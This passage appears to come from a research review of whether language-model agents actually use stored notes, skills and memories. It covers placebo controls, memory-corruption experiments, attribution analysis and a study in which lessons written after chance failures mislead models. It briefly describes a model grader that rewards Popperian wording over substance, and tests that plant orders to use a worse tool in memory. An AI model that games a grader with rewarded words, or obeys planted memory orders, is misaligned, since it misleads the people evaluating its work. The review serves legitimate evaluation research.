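| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

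Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Coder lost more than three points when given a skill unrelated to the project. Qwen did slightly better with the real skill than with the unrelated one, but still worse than with no skill. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash did about as well with the unrelated skill as with none. They did slightly worse with the real skill, mostly because of its content. A shorter skill might help the first two models, but the other two would need different advice.

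The distinction between content and presence is less certain than the table suggests. The content effects are all under 1.5 points, and the placebos were also web-development skills. An unrelated skill might recommend a framework that the project does not use, and some of the "presence" effect would then come from misleading content.

With the real skill, between 17% (Qwen) and 36% (DeepSeek) of pairs improved. In 60% to 95% of those pairs, depending on the model, the real skill also beat the placebo. This is some evidence that the content helps, but it is weaker than it seems because both comparisons use the same runs with the real skill. A pair that improved only because of a few lucky runs would tend to pass both tests.

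### A coding skill modelled on Popper

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses instead of looking for confirmation. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) studied a skill that applies this idea to programming. It tells the model to treat its program as a conjecture and devise severe tests that could refute it.

İşcan compared the full skill with no skill and with two controls. One control kept the section headings and the required output format but had no procedure under the headings. The other was a placebo of similar length that gave general advice on good programming practice, with nothing from Popper. İşcan preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data.

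The models wrote short Python programs for HumanEval+, a benchmark that runs each program against a large set of tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 95.1 | 34.8 |
| Full skill | 95.7 | 56.7 |
| Headings only | 95.7 | 56.7 |
| Placebo | 96.9 | 54.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 155 of 163 problems without the skill, which left little room for improvement (a ceiling effect). Even a perfect score with the skill would have been a gain of only 4.9 points, just short of the five that İşcan had set as the criterion for success, so the experiment could not have confirmed the hypothesis. Claude also ran inside Claude Code, which may have added its own instructions to the "no skill" prompt.

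The small model, with half a billion parameters, had far more room to improve. The presence effect is 19.5 points (54.3 − 34.8) and the content effect is 2.4 points, with an interval from −4.3 to +9.2. The model solved 93 of 164 problems with the full skill and also 93 with only its headings, though the two prompts gave different results on 24 problems. The interval for the difference is −6.1 to +6.1. Most of the gain did not depend on Popper's procedure, but the procedure may still have added a few points.

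"Presence" is a broad category here because the placebo contained relevant programming advice. The headings-only version also kept the instructions on output format, and the grading software had to extract a function from each response before testing it. Some of the 22-point gain might come from functions being easier to extract. İşcan had not yet sorted the failures by type, so how much this contributed is unknown.

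The scoring method also limits what the result can show. In best-of-eight scoring, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. A prompt that leads to one correct program in eight gets the same credit as one that leads to eight. Most users would see only one attempt, and with a single attempt the small model solved 5.5% of problems without the skill and 37.2% with it. İşcan did not collect single-attempt results for the headings or the placebo. The full skill could therefore be more reliable than either of them, even though all three did about equally well on best-of-eight.

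The procedure may also have failed to help in this setting because, as İşcan points out, the skill describes severe tests but does not run any. A version that made the model run its tests and respond to the failures could do better.

İşcan's results also show how a grader can reward wording as if it were substance. In a separate exercise with three cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses on a 20-point scale. The average rose from 4.62 with no skill to 9.11 with headings only and 14.38 with the full skill. The gap of more than five points between headings only and the full skill may partly reflect wording, because the same grader gave 10 points out of 20 for substance to a response that contained only Popperian labels, with no code or procedure. Running the code avoids this problem, but a placebo offers little protection against it, because the real note can teach the model to use words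 that the grader rewards.

### Feedback on failed programs

Advice can also address a specific mistake, like the reflections a Reflexion agent writes after a failed attempt. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, July 2026), a second preregistered study, tested whether information about errors helps a small model repair its programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had four attempts at each of 40 difficult programming problems, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the public tests.

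The main condition used a learned prompt, for which a separate program, called a controller, chose facts about the model's errors and adjusted its choices during the run. One placebo kept the prompt's task and layout but replaced the facts with a block with no content. Another placebo used facts about errors from a different problem. The last condition used the same controller with its learning switched off.

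| Condition | Problems solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Placebo without error facts | 12 |
| Learned prompt | 10 |
| Error facts from another problem | 8 |
| Controller with learning switched off | 7 |

İşcan had required the learned prompt to solve at least three more problems than the frozen controller and at least five more than each placebo. It solved three more than the frozen controller but did not beat every placebo by five. Without the placebos, those three extra problems might have been mistaken for evidence that the error information was useful.

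The study was too small to show that the information was useless. The learned prompt and the mismatched facts led to different outcomes on only six problems, with the learned prompt doing better on four and the mismatched facts on two (p = 0.34). İşcan designed the comparison to detect a difference of about five problems and does not claim that the conditions are equivalent. The placebo's lead of two problems is just as uncertain. The gap between 12 and 7 does not isolate the effect of having notes present, because the frozen controller also wrote prompts and so was not a true no-note condition.

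An early version of the first placebo removed the error facts, but it also replaced the programming task with a generic prompt and a made-up function name, so almost any real feedback would have beaten it. İşcan found this fault in a pilot and restored the task before the main experiment. The same mistake would be easy to make with distilled notes, for example if a note also reminds the agent which tools it has and the placebo leaves that reminder out.

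### Experiments in which content mattered

Other controlled experiments have found large content effects. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 prepared pairs of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, with one useful and one harmful skill for the same kind of situation. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23.0% of attempts with no skill, 40.0% with the useful skills and 20.0% with the harmful ones. Having a skill on the right subject cannot explain the gain, because the harmful skills were on the right subject too. Most of the 20-point gap between the two kinds comes from the useful skills, which raised the success rate by 17 points, while the harmful ones lowered it by three. The published totals are not enough to estimate uncertainty, which matters with only 30 tasks.

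Another way to test this is to keep the text the same and change the task. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) paired stored memories with questions whose answers depended on them, and with similar questions whose answers did not. A memory improved the result in 36.0% of the pairings where the answer depended on it and 6.8% of those where it did not. Length and style cannot explain the difference, because the same memories appeared in both groups. The two groups of questions were also about equally hard. Without the memory, the model answered 11.5% of the first group correctly and 14.4% of the second.

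Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured models' choices rather than their success. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using search results fixed in advance. When the prompt included a memory that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. An irrelevant memory about houseplants produced no detectable change on average, although some models reacted to it.

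Saved notes can matter to agents as well. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), erasing an agent's notes partway through a task lowered success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes of equal length from another task lowered it by 11.5 points.

Most of these texts gave the model something it could not have known, such as a fact, a user's preference or its own progress on the task. The generated data-science skills and the Popper skill mainly described ways of working that a model might already know. This could explain why their content made so little difference, but none of the studies tested this directly. Content can also have a large effect with very little reasoning, because a model can use a stored fact or favour a named publisher without working out how a general lesson applies to a new case.

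### Irrelevant text can have effects of its own

The subtraction is easiest to interpret if the placebo itself has no effect on the score. Suppose an agent scores 50% with no note and 60% with the real one. If the placebo distracts the agent and lowers its score to 45%, the content effect is 15 points. If the placebo makes the agent more careful and raises its score to 58%, the content effect is only two points, even though the real note and its total benefit of 10 points are unchanged.

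Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, showed that irrelevant text can greatly affect scores. They used a language model to write prompts unrelated to the task, and a word filter to reject any that used terms such as "number", "equation" and "calculate" when the task was mathematics. The prompts described personas, rituals or writing styles, but still told the model to answer the question. The team tested 24 candidates, asked for variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the winning prompt on questions not used in the search.

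Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with spurious prompts, compared with 60.1% with the best of seven standard reasoning prompts and 68.0% with prompts that an automatic optimiser had tuned for each benchmark. But the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, scored slightly lower with spurious prompts (42.7%) than with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning (43.8%).

Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish prompts, made mostly of digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, with just enough English to specify the form of the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with readable spurious prompts and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. So meaningless filler may not be neutral either. Some of the improvement may come from the answer-format instructions, which even the gibberish prompts included.

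These prompts are an extreme case because the team searched for text that worked. A researcher who writes a single placebo about office supplies is unlikely to see such a large benefit. The prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Olmo-3-7B scored 89.7% with the prompt selected for it on that set, but only 14.2% with the prompt selected for medical questions. An irrelevant text can therefore seem harmless on one set of tasks and greatly lower scores on another.

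Training data is one possible explanation for such effects. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They fixed the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's response as a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay", which raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

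The opening contains no advice about mathematics. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training data, so the word seems to act as a cue for that kind of text. Responses with the cue were longer, but length alone does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses about twice as long and scored below the model with no cue.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for that stage and retrained the model on less text. When they started its responses with "Chicken" instead of "Okay", it scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. They also tested a prompt instruction by replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, about the same as the retrained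 model's 15% with "Think step by step".

This evidence comes from base models, and most of it concerns the start of the response rather than notes in the prompt. But it shows that a phrase can improve reasoning because of the text it accompanied in training, regardless of the phrase's meaning. A distilled note might work in the same way. If the note contains a phrase that triggers careful step-by-step work and the placebo does not, the test will show a content effect even if the model doesn't use the note's advice.

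### Choosing more than one placebo

A single placebo note can therefore be misleading, because its particular wording may have an unusual effect or because it may differ from the real note in more than its advice.

The remedy for unusual wording is to use several texts of the same kind. Huang's only irrelevant subject was office supplies, and a skill about gardening or tax returns might have given a different result. Yang and Fan drew their placebos from a collection of skills, which makes the average less dependent on any one text. With several placebos, the content effect is the score with the real note minus their average score. The spread is informative too. If placebos on different subjects score between 52% and 61%, a real note that scores 60% has not clearly shown that its advice matters. (How many runs this takes is a question for significance tests.)

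Using different kinds of placebo addresses the other problem. In the self-repair study, the model solved two fewer problems with the learned prompt than with a placebo without error facts, and two more than with a placebo with error facts from another problem. Both differences could be due to chance, but even in a larger study, the first comparison would test whether error facts are better than none, and the second whether they have to be the right facts.

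For the Kirill notes, advice about office supplies would test whether any instructions of the same length have the same effect. Lessons from household tasks would test whether general good habits are enough. Neither control contains phrases such as "exact name", which might prompt a more careful search by themselves. A third control could reverse the advice but keep those phrases. If the agent searched just as carefully with the reversed notes, the effect would come from the phrases rather than the advice.

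## Do agents react when their notes are corrupted or replaced?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested four memory systems on nine benchmarks with 13 language models, damaging either the notes or the full records of past attempts. Agents usually succeeded less often when the records were damaged, but mostly not when the notes were, even if they had no other memory. The team concludes that agents often disregard or misread distilled advice, but the experiments better support the weaker claim that the content of the notes had little effect on success in these systems.

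### What the team changed

The four systems are ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory. G-Memory serves a group of agents that work on a task together and share one memory.

| System | What the agent receives | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Notes and records of similar successes | HotpotQA, ALFWorld, WebShop |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Strategies and code snippets, plus the three most similar past questions with the model's answers | AIME 2024, Game of 24, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro |
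| ReasoningBank | The three most relevant notes | WebArena |
| G-Memory | Notes and records from earlier group work | FEVER, ALFWorld |

WebShop simulates an online shop with over a million products. AIME is a school mathematics competition, the MMLU-Pro questions cover physics and engineering, and FEVER tasks involve judging whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. Five of the nine benchmarks had 100 tasks each. ALFWorld had 134, and WebArena was the largest with 584.

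The team damaged records in three ways and notes in four. The table shows the versions for the question about Grand Duke Kirill's wife.

| Damage | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Records: empty | "Here are some examples", with nothing below |
| Records: shuffled | The Sheppard and Whitaker record in the wrong order, with the confirmation and final answer before the searches |
| Records: irrelevant | A question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, searches for two mathematicians, and the answer "yes" |
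| Notes: empty | The line introducing past experience, with nothing below |
| Notes: corrupted | The two real notes, with error markers in place of some words |
| Notes: irrelevant | One remark about literature and one about art |
| Notes: filler | Two items made of dots, asterisks and other symbols |

The corrupted notes are a weak test. In the printed example, error markers replace three of the 54 words and two more words are missing, but the advice to look up the exact name is still readable. An agent that followed it would behave as before, and the experiment would count that as a failure to react. The appendix also mentions inverting the logic of the advice, which would be much more informative, but the example doesn't do this.

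The irrelevant remarks and the symbols do remove the advice. They are also far shorter than the real notes (the two remarks total 12 words), but the difference in length matters less here than in most placebo tests because, surprisingly, success hardly dropped.

A bigger problem is that the records are damaged more severely than the notes. The irrelevant record shows an agent answering "yes" to a question about a place, which is a bad example to imitate. Records also show the agent how to write a valid search or submit an answer. An agent that loses them may fail because it no longer has an example of the correct format, even if it never drew a general lesson from them. The notes in the example don't show how to do either.

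### Damaged records cost more than damaged notes

The clearest published figures come from G-Memory on ALFWorld, with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the model. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 134.

| Change to the memory | Success (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 105 |
| Notes replaced with filler | 77.6 | 104 |
| Records of the agents' own work emptied | 71.6 | 96 |
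| Human-written example records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 | 64 |

Replacing the notes with symbols reduced the number of completed tasks by one. Replacing the examples reduced it by 41, far more than chance could explain. People wrote those examples, so the largest drop is weak evidence about whether agents learn from their own experience. Emptying the agents' own records reduced the number by nine, which could be chance.

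ExpeL produced a similar pattern with both GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B. With the Qwen model, corrupting the notes had little or no effect on HotpotQA and WebShop scores. Corrupted notes and filler each lowered ALFWorld scores slightly, but by less than damaged records did.

An agent given both notes and records might neglect the notes because the records already show it what to do. ReasoningBank can be used to check this because it supplies only notes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, corrupted, irrelevant and filler notes lowered WebArena scores only slightly, and on some sites the scores stayed level or rose. Removing the notes, however, lowered success. If both findings are reliable, some of ReasoningBank's benefit comes from having items of text in the prompt, regardless of their content.

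However, the notes may not have helped much in the first place. When Ye and colleagues repeated the ReasoningBank experiments with GPT-5-mini, real notes added only 1.5 points on WebArena. If notes help so little, replacing them with symbols cannot lower the score much, even if the agent reads every word.

The asymmetry persisted in newer and larger models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They conclude that larger models perform better but do not reliably become more faithful to their notes.

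Small samples limit all of these comparisons. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error for its score on 100 tasks is about 10 points in each direction. Using the same tasks in every condition narrows the margin for the difference between two scores, but a real effect of three or four points could still go undetected.

The scores also appear to come from single runs, since they correspond to whole numbers of tasks. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness in sampling. The appendix lists a temperature of 0.7 for ReasoningBank, which normally adds randomness, but also describes the decoding as greedy, which is equivalent to temperature 0. Either way, one run per condition doesn't show how much scores vary between runs, and that variation can be large.

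Task success is also an indirect measure of faithfulness, since an agent can change its method without changing its score. Notes could cause an agent to succeed on some tasks and fail on as many others, which would leave the average unchanged.

Despite these objections, the finding about scores holds. Across several systems and many models, replacing notes with irrelevant text or symbols rarely caused a large drop in success, and in at least one setting the agents depended much more on worked examples. This is a serious problem for the claim that a system's gains come from the wisdom in its notes. But it does not establish that agents ignore the content of their notes, and some of the team's own evidence suggests that they don't.

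### Vague or mismatched notes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose three causes for the weak effect of notes. One is that the notes themselves are poor. To investigate, they collected WebArena tasks that an agent passed without notes and failed with ReasoningBank's notes, and sorted these failures into three types:

- Distraction: the notes draw the agent towards a different goal from the user's.
- Overreliance: the agent trusts an assumption in the notes, for instance about a page's layout, instead of inspecting the page.
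- Premature inference: the agent concludes from past patterns that something must be so, and skips a check or stops early.

The table gives each type's share of the failures in per cent, for two of the three models.

| Model and site | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shop | 45.2 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shop administration | 40.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
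| Gemini 2.5 Flash, forum | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, map | 18.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 79.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop administration | 75.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, forum | 61.9 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, map | 74.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |

Distraction was the most common type of failure on every site for both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, and it made up 60.9% to 86.7% of Qwen3-14B's failures. Gemini's failures were more mixed. The failure counts behind these percentages are probably small. For example, Gemini's percentages for the shop are consistent with 14, 10 and 7 failures out of 31.

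The table describes only the tasks that notes appear to have changed from success to failure. Without the number that changed from failure to success, it cannot show whether the notes did more harm than good. Some tasks would also change from success to failure between any two runs, even if the notes had no effect.

These failures count against the claim that agents disregard notes, because an agent distracted by a note has reacted to it. In one printed case, a customer wants to know the refund, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent found a cancelled order from October 2022 and considered opening it to check the shipping fee. It then recalled a note that advised against opening the details when the total was already visible, so it reported $2,126.32 from the summary page.

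It is less clear whether the note also caused the failure. The agent's answer with notes was marked incomplete. Without notes, the agent opened a different order, number 170, and reported its total of $365.42, which was accepted as correct. But another of the team's cases shows the same order, with the same total, dated 17 May 2023, so it cannot be the order that the customer cancelled in 2022. The success without notes therefore looks like a grading error. The agent with notes had at least found an order from the right year.

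The example of premature inference has a different weakness. A user asked for the most recent order being processed, and the agent with notes reported a cancelled order, while the agent without notes skipped that order and found a pending one. Nothing in the printed reasoning of the agent with notes refers to a note, so the mistake could have happened anyway. Part of the overreliance example is more convincing. The agent looked for Anker chargers, saw unrelated products, and cited a note about absent search results as its reason for telling the user there were none. However, it had typed the search terms without pressing Enter, which the agent without notes did press.

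### The pull of the current task

Another proposed cause is internal to the model, which may attend mostly to the growing account of the current task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues divided the prompt into the system instructions, the notes, the old records and that account, then used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each part influenced the output.

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. In the standard form of integrated gradients, a researcher starts with a neutral input, such as a blank one, moves towards the real input in small steps, and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Each part's contribution is the average of its sensitivities multiplied by the total change in that part.

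The formula that Zhao, Wang and colleagues give is simpler, because it takes a single gradient at the real prompt. It works as follows:

1. Take the prompt from just before the agent's final action, together with the output that followed.
2. Compute the loss L, which is low if the model considered that output probable and high if it did not.
3. For each prompt token i and output token j, find the attention weight A(i, j), which describes how strongly the model draws on token i when it produces token j. A model has many such weights for each pair, spread over its layers.
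4. Multiply each weight by the size of its gradient: score(i, j) = A(i, j) × |∂L/∂A(i, j)|. The score is high when the model attends to a token and a small change in that attention would also change the loss.
5. Add up the scores over the output tokens, then average them over the tokens in each part of the prompt.

Suppose the model gives a word in the notes and a word in the latest web page the same attention weight, 0.2. If their gradients are 0.01 and 0.5, multiplying weight by gradient gives scores of 0.002 and 0.1, so the word on the page has 50 times the influence on this output.

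This calculation was still too demanding for long prompts, so the team approximated it. They measured how sensitive the loss was to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, and averaged the results. They cite earlier work in which this measure correlated strongly with the attention-based one.

On ALFWorld with ExpeL and Qwen3-32B, the notes scored low in every layer, whether they were real, corrupted or irrelevant. The old records had a moderate, stable score, and the account of the current task dominated the later layers. The other Qwen3 models, down to 1.7 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

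This is good evidence that the notes had little direct influence on the final action, but much weaker evidence about their influence on the whole attempt. Suppose a note leads an agent to look for a pan on the stove. By the time the agent is about to put the pan down, the note is no longer useful. The account of the current task now includes the agent's walk to the stove, so the method attributes the note's earlier influence to that account. Scores from the first few actions would be a fairer test.

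Averaging over tokens can also hide a note's influence. If a single phrase in a long note determines an action, the other words lower the note's score. A higher score does not necessarily mean that the model is using any advice, either. When the team emptied the notes and left only the introductory line, that part of the prompt scored higher in the early and middle layers than it had with the notes in place, even though it no longer contained any lessons.

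### Tasks where the notes add little

The remaining explanation is that a model may already know enough to do the task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this using ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so each score is the number of correct answers out of 100.

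| Memory | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Records empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Records shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Records irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Notes empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Notes corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Notes irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Notes filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

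On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with every kind of damage than with its original memory. On Musique it did slightly worse with every kind, and the smaller model usually did better. None of the differences from the original memory exceeds seven questions, and they don't form a consistent pattern. Damaging the records makes no clear difference either, so the asymmetry between records and notes disappears here.

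So the value of a memory depends on the task. Qwen3-32B got 38 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 52 of the Musique questions wrong, and Qwen3-14B got 63 wrong on Musique, which left plenty of room for a useful memory to help. The scores therefore don't show that the models already had enough knowledge. A simpler reading is that general advice about searching did not supply what they lacked, which might have been a particular fact, a better search or an answer in the exact form the grader required.

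Advice of this kind raised HotpotQA scores when Zhao, Huang and colleagues first tested ExpeL, but newer models may need it less. To tell whether a model doesn't need its notes or fails to use them, a researcher could find tasks the model fails without memory, write notes that address those failures, and then corrupt only those notes.

### Letting the agent ask

In a follow-up experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, told agents that they could consult past experience and supplied it only when an agent asked. GPT-5.2 almost never asked, and with ReasoningBank it averaged 0.00 requests per task on ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA. Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17 requests per task on ALFWorld, but only 0.13 on WebShop and 0.42 on HotpotQA.

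For the two models that asked for notes most often, the team compared giving the agent real notes when it asked, nothing when it asked, or real notes at random moments. The table gives the scores with ReasoningBank.

| Model and benchmark | Notes on request | Nothing on request | Notes at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.37 | 71.64 | 68.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.66 | 54.56 | 49.94 |
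| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 45.33 | 43.00 | 44.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.79 | 86.57 | 84.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.33 | 50.92 | 48.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HotpotQA | 55.00 | 53.00 | 52.00 |

Withholding the notes lowered the score in every comparison, including all six with G-Memory, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. Notes that arrived at random moments were usually worse than an empty reply, so the same advice can help at one step and get in the way at another. This fits the idea that agents neglect notes partly because the notes arrive when they aren't useful.

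Some of the measured effect must be noise. With G-Memory on WebShop, Qwen3-32B asked for experience only 0.04 times per task, so at most about one task in 25 involved a request. Withholding the reply could therefore have lowered the score by at most about four points, but the score fell by 6.0. Scores fell in all twelve cases, which is still some evidence that receiving the notes helps. This doesn't show that their content was responsible, because no agent that asked for notes received irrelevant ones instead.

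*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* has a better design for that purpose. The researchers let an agent work until the system first cleared its context, then continued copies of the attempt with the saved notes intact, blank, or replaced with notes from another task. The copies were identical up to that point, which removes much of the chance variation between separate runs. Blanking the notes and replacing them each lowered the success rate in all four environments. The largest drop was 29.4 points with blank notes, in a shopping environment, and 16.7 points with another task's notes, in a research environment. But this agent had been trained with reinforcement learning to use its memory files, and its notes recorded progress on the current task rather than general lessons from earlier ones.

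An agent may follow advice in its notes even when it should reject it. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. A new question kept the familiar wording but asked for the plain total, 61. The agent worked out that 61 was correct, doubled it anyway and answered 122. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), stored corrections normally include a statement of when they apply. Deleting that statement raised harmful use of the corrections from 11.8% to 34.2% on tasks that only looked familiar.

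A change in success after an agent's memory is corrupted or replaced does not show which part of the memory the agent used. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) makes this point about robots that store information from earlier observations. In one test, access to memory raised success modestly, but the interventions could not show that the robot had used the one fact the task required.

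## How can the effect of a single lesson be measured?

To measure one lesson's effect, a researcher has to add or remove it while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The main difficulty is that results vary from run to run. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) ran the same coding tasks twice with a small Gemma 4 model, and the outcome changed about one time in five. With that much variation, it is hard to detect a lesson that changes the outcome of one task in 50.

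Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, found this problem in a system that keeps a new skill only if the agent's average reward rises. The system kept or rejected skills based on differences of 0.6 to 2 points. But when the team removed one skill and retested the agent on 314 questions, they could measure that skill's effect only to within about four points.

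Success is also a coarse measure. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined 383 attempts in which an agent made good use of a memory, and the agent still failed in 89 of them. Of the 383 attempts, 260 were on tasks that the agent had already solved in all four runs without memory, so the score had almost no room to rise.

Researchers can get a clearer signal in two ways. They can measure a choice that the lesson should affect, immediately after the model reads the lesson. Or they can keep success as the measure but vary many lessons at random over hundreds of attempts. Two studies from October 2026 show how each method works.

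### A lesson written after bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether an agent that fails by chance writes a lesson that misleads it next time. The experiment uses 256 invented tasks, called worlds, each with two tools that do the same job at the same cost. In one world, the tools are two backup tools named Ellery and Aldous. A log shows that Ellery succeeded in 309 of its last 365 runs (84.7%) and Aldous in 196 of 365 (53.7%). One more failure would lower Ellery's rate to 84.4%, and one more success would raise Aldous's to 53.8%, so no single result is a good reason to switch.

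Each trial has four steps:

1. A script writes the record of a previous run. The agent in the record chooses the more reliable tool and gives its reliability as the reason. The script then assigns the outcome, which is either a success or a temporary error.
2. A model reads this record and writes a lesson, using lightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank. That system has one instruction for successes and another for failures.
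3. A fresh session of the same model receives the task, the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item.
4. This second session, the reader, names the tool it would call first. No tool actually runs.

Some readers get a memory item containing the lesson that matches the previous run, and others get the lesson written from the opposite outcome. Control readers get either an irrelevant fact in the same format or a plain instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed and published the protocol before the main run, which produced 90,084 valid answers from 11 models. The table gives the average percentage of answers that named the worse tool.

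| Memory item | Previous run failed | Previous run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Order to use the worse tool | 17.6 | 15.0 |

Nakayashiki's main measure is a difference-in-differences, which compares one change with another. Let Y be the percentage of answers that name the worse tool:

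effect = (Y[failure, matching lesson] − Y[success, matching lesson]) − (Y[failure, irrelevant fact] − Y[success, irrelevant fact])

With the figures in the table, this is:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.5 − 0.3 = 11.2 points

The first bracket is the difference a failure makes to readers who have the matching lesson. Some of it could be a reaction to the news of the failure, which all readers receive. The second bracket measures that reaction in readers whose memory item is useless, and subtracting it leaves the part that depends on the lesson. The 95% interval for this remaining difference is 9.7 to 12.6 points, so chance in the choice of worlds is unlikely to explain it.

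The lesson written from a success is an even closer control than the irrelevant fact, because the same model wrote it about the same task in the same format. It left the rate at 0.4%, so having a lesson on the right subject in the prompt was not enough to change the choice.

The lesson written from the failure had almost no effect on readers who learned that the previous run had succeeded. It seems to have changed how readers responded to a failure, but the experiment cannot show whether the advice caused the change or the lesson merely drew attention to the failure a second time. Nakayashiki suggests testing a memory item that records the failure without giving advice.

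In the backup world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run before finishing. This advice was reasonable for the run that failed, but the reader applied it to the first choice of the next run and picked Aldous. When given the irrelevant fact instead of this lesson, the reader picked Ellery and cited its better record. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 drew the opposite lesson from a failure, writing that about one run in eight would fail anyway and that the agent should keep using the more reliable tool.

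### Which models the lessons misled

The effect averages 11.2 points but varies widely between models. In the table, the lesson effect is the difference-in-differences, and the order effect is the average rise in worse-tool choices caused by the bare order. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | Lesson effect | Order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35.2 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 21.0 |
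| Mistral Large 4 | 16.6 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 54.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed the bare order, but their own lessons still misled them. A test that only planted bad orders in memory would have missed the problem in both models. The reason for the difference is unknown, but it may be that a lesson comes with an explanation and the order did not.

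Each model read only its own lessons, so the table doesn't show whether Qwen writes worse lessons than Claude or relies more heavily on the lessons it reads. Giving each model the other models' lessons too would distinguish these two explanations.

The lesson effect also depended heavily on the log's description of failures. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the effect was 18.1 points. Without the statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching is not clearly a mistake, and the 4.2 points are the better estimate of clear errors. The larger effect is still odd, because everything in the lesson came from a run that the reader had already been told about. But the reader was told only that its memory came from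 earlier runs of the task, so it may have treated the lesson as evidence from more than that one run.

### Why failures misled and successes did not

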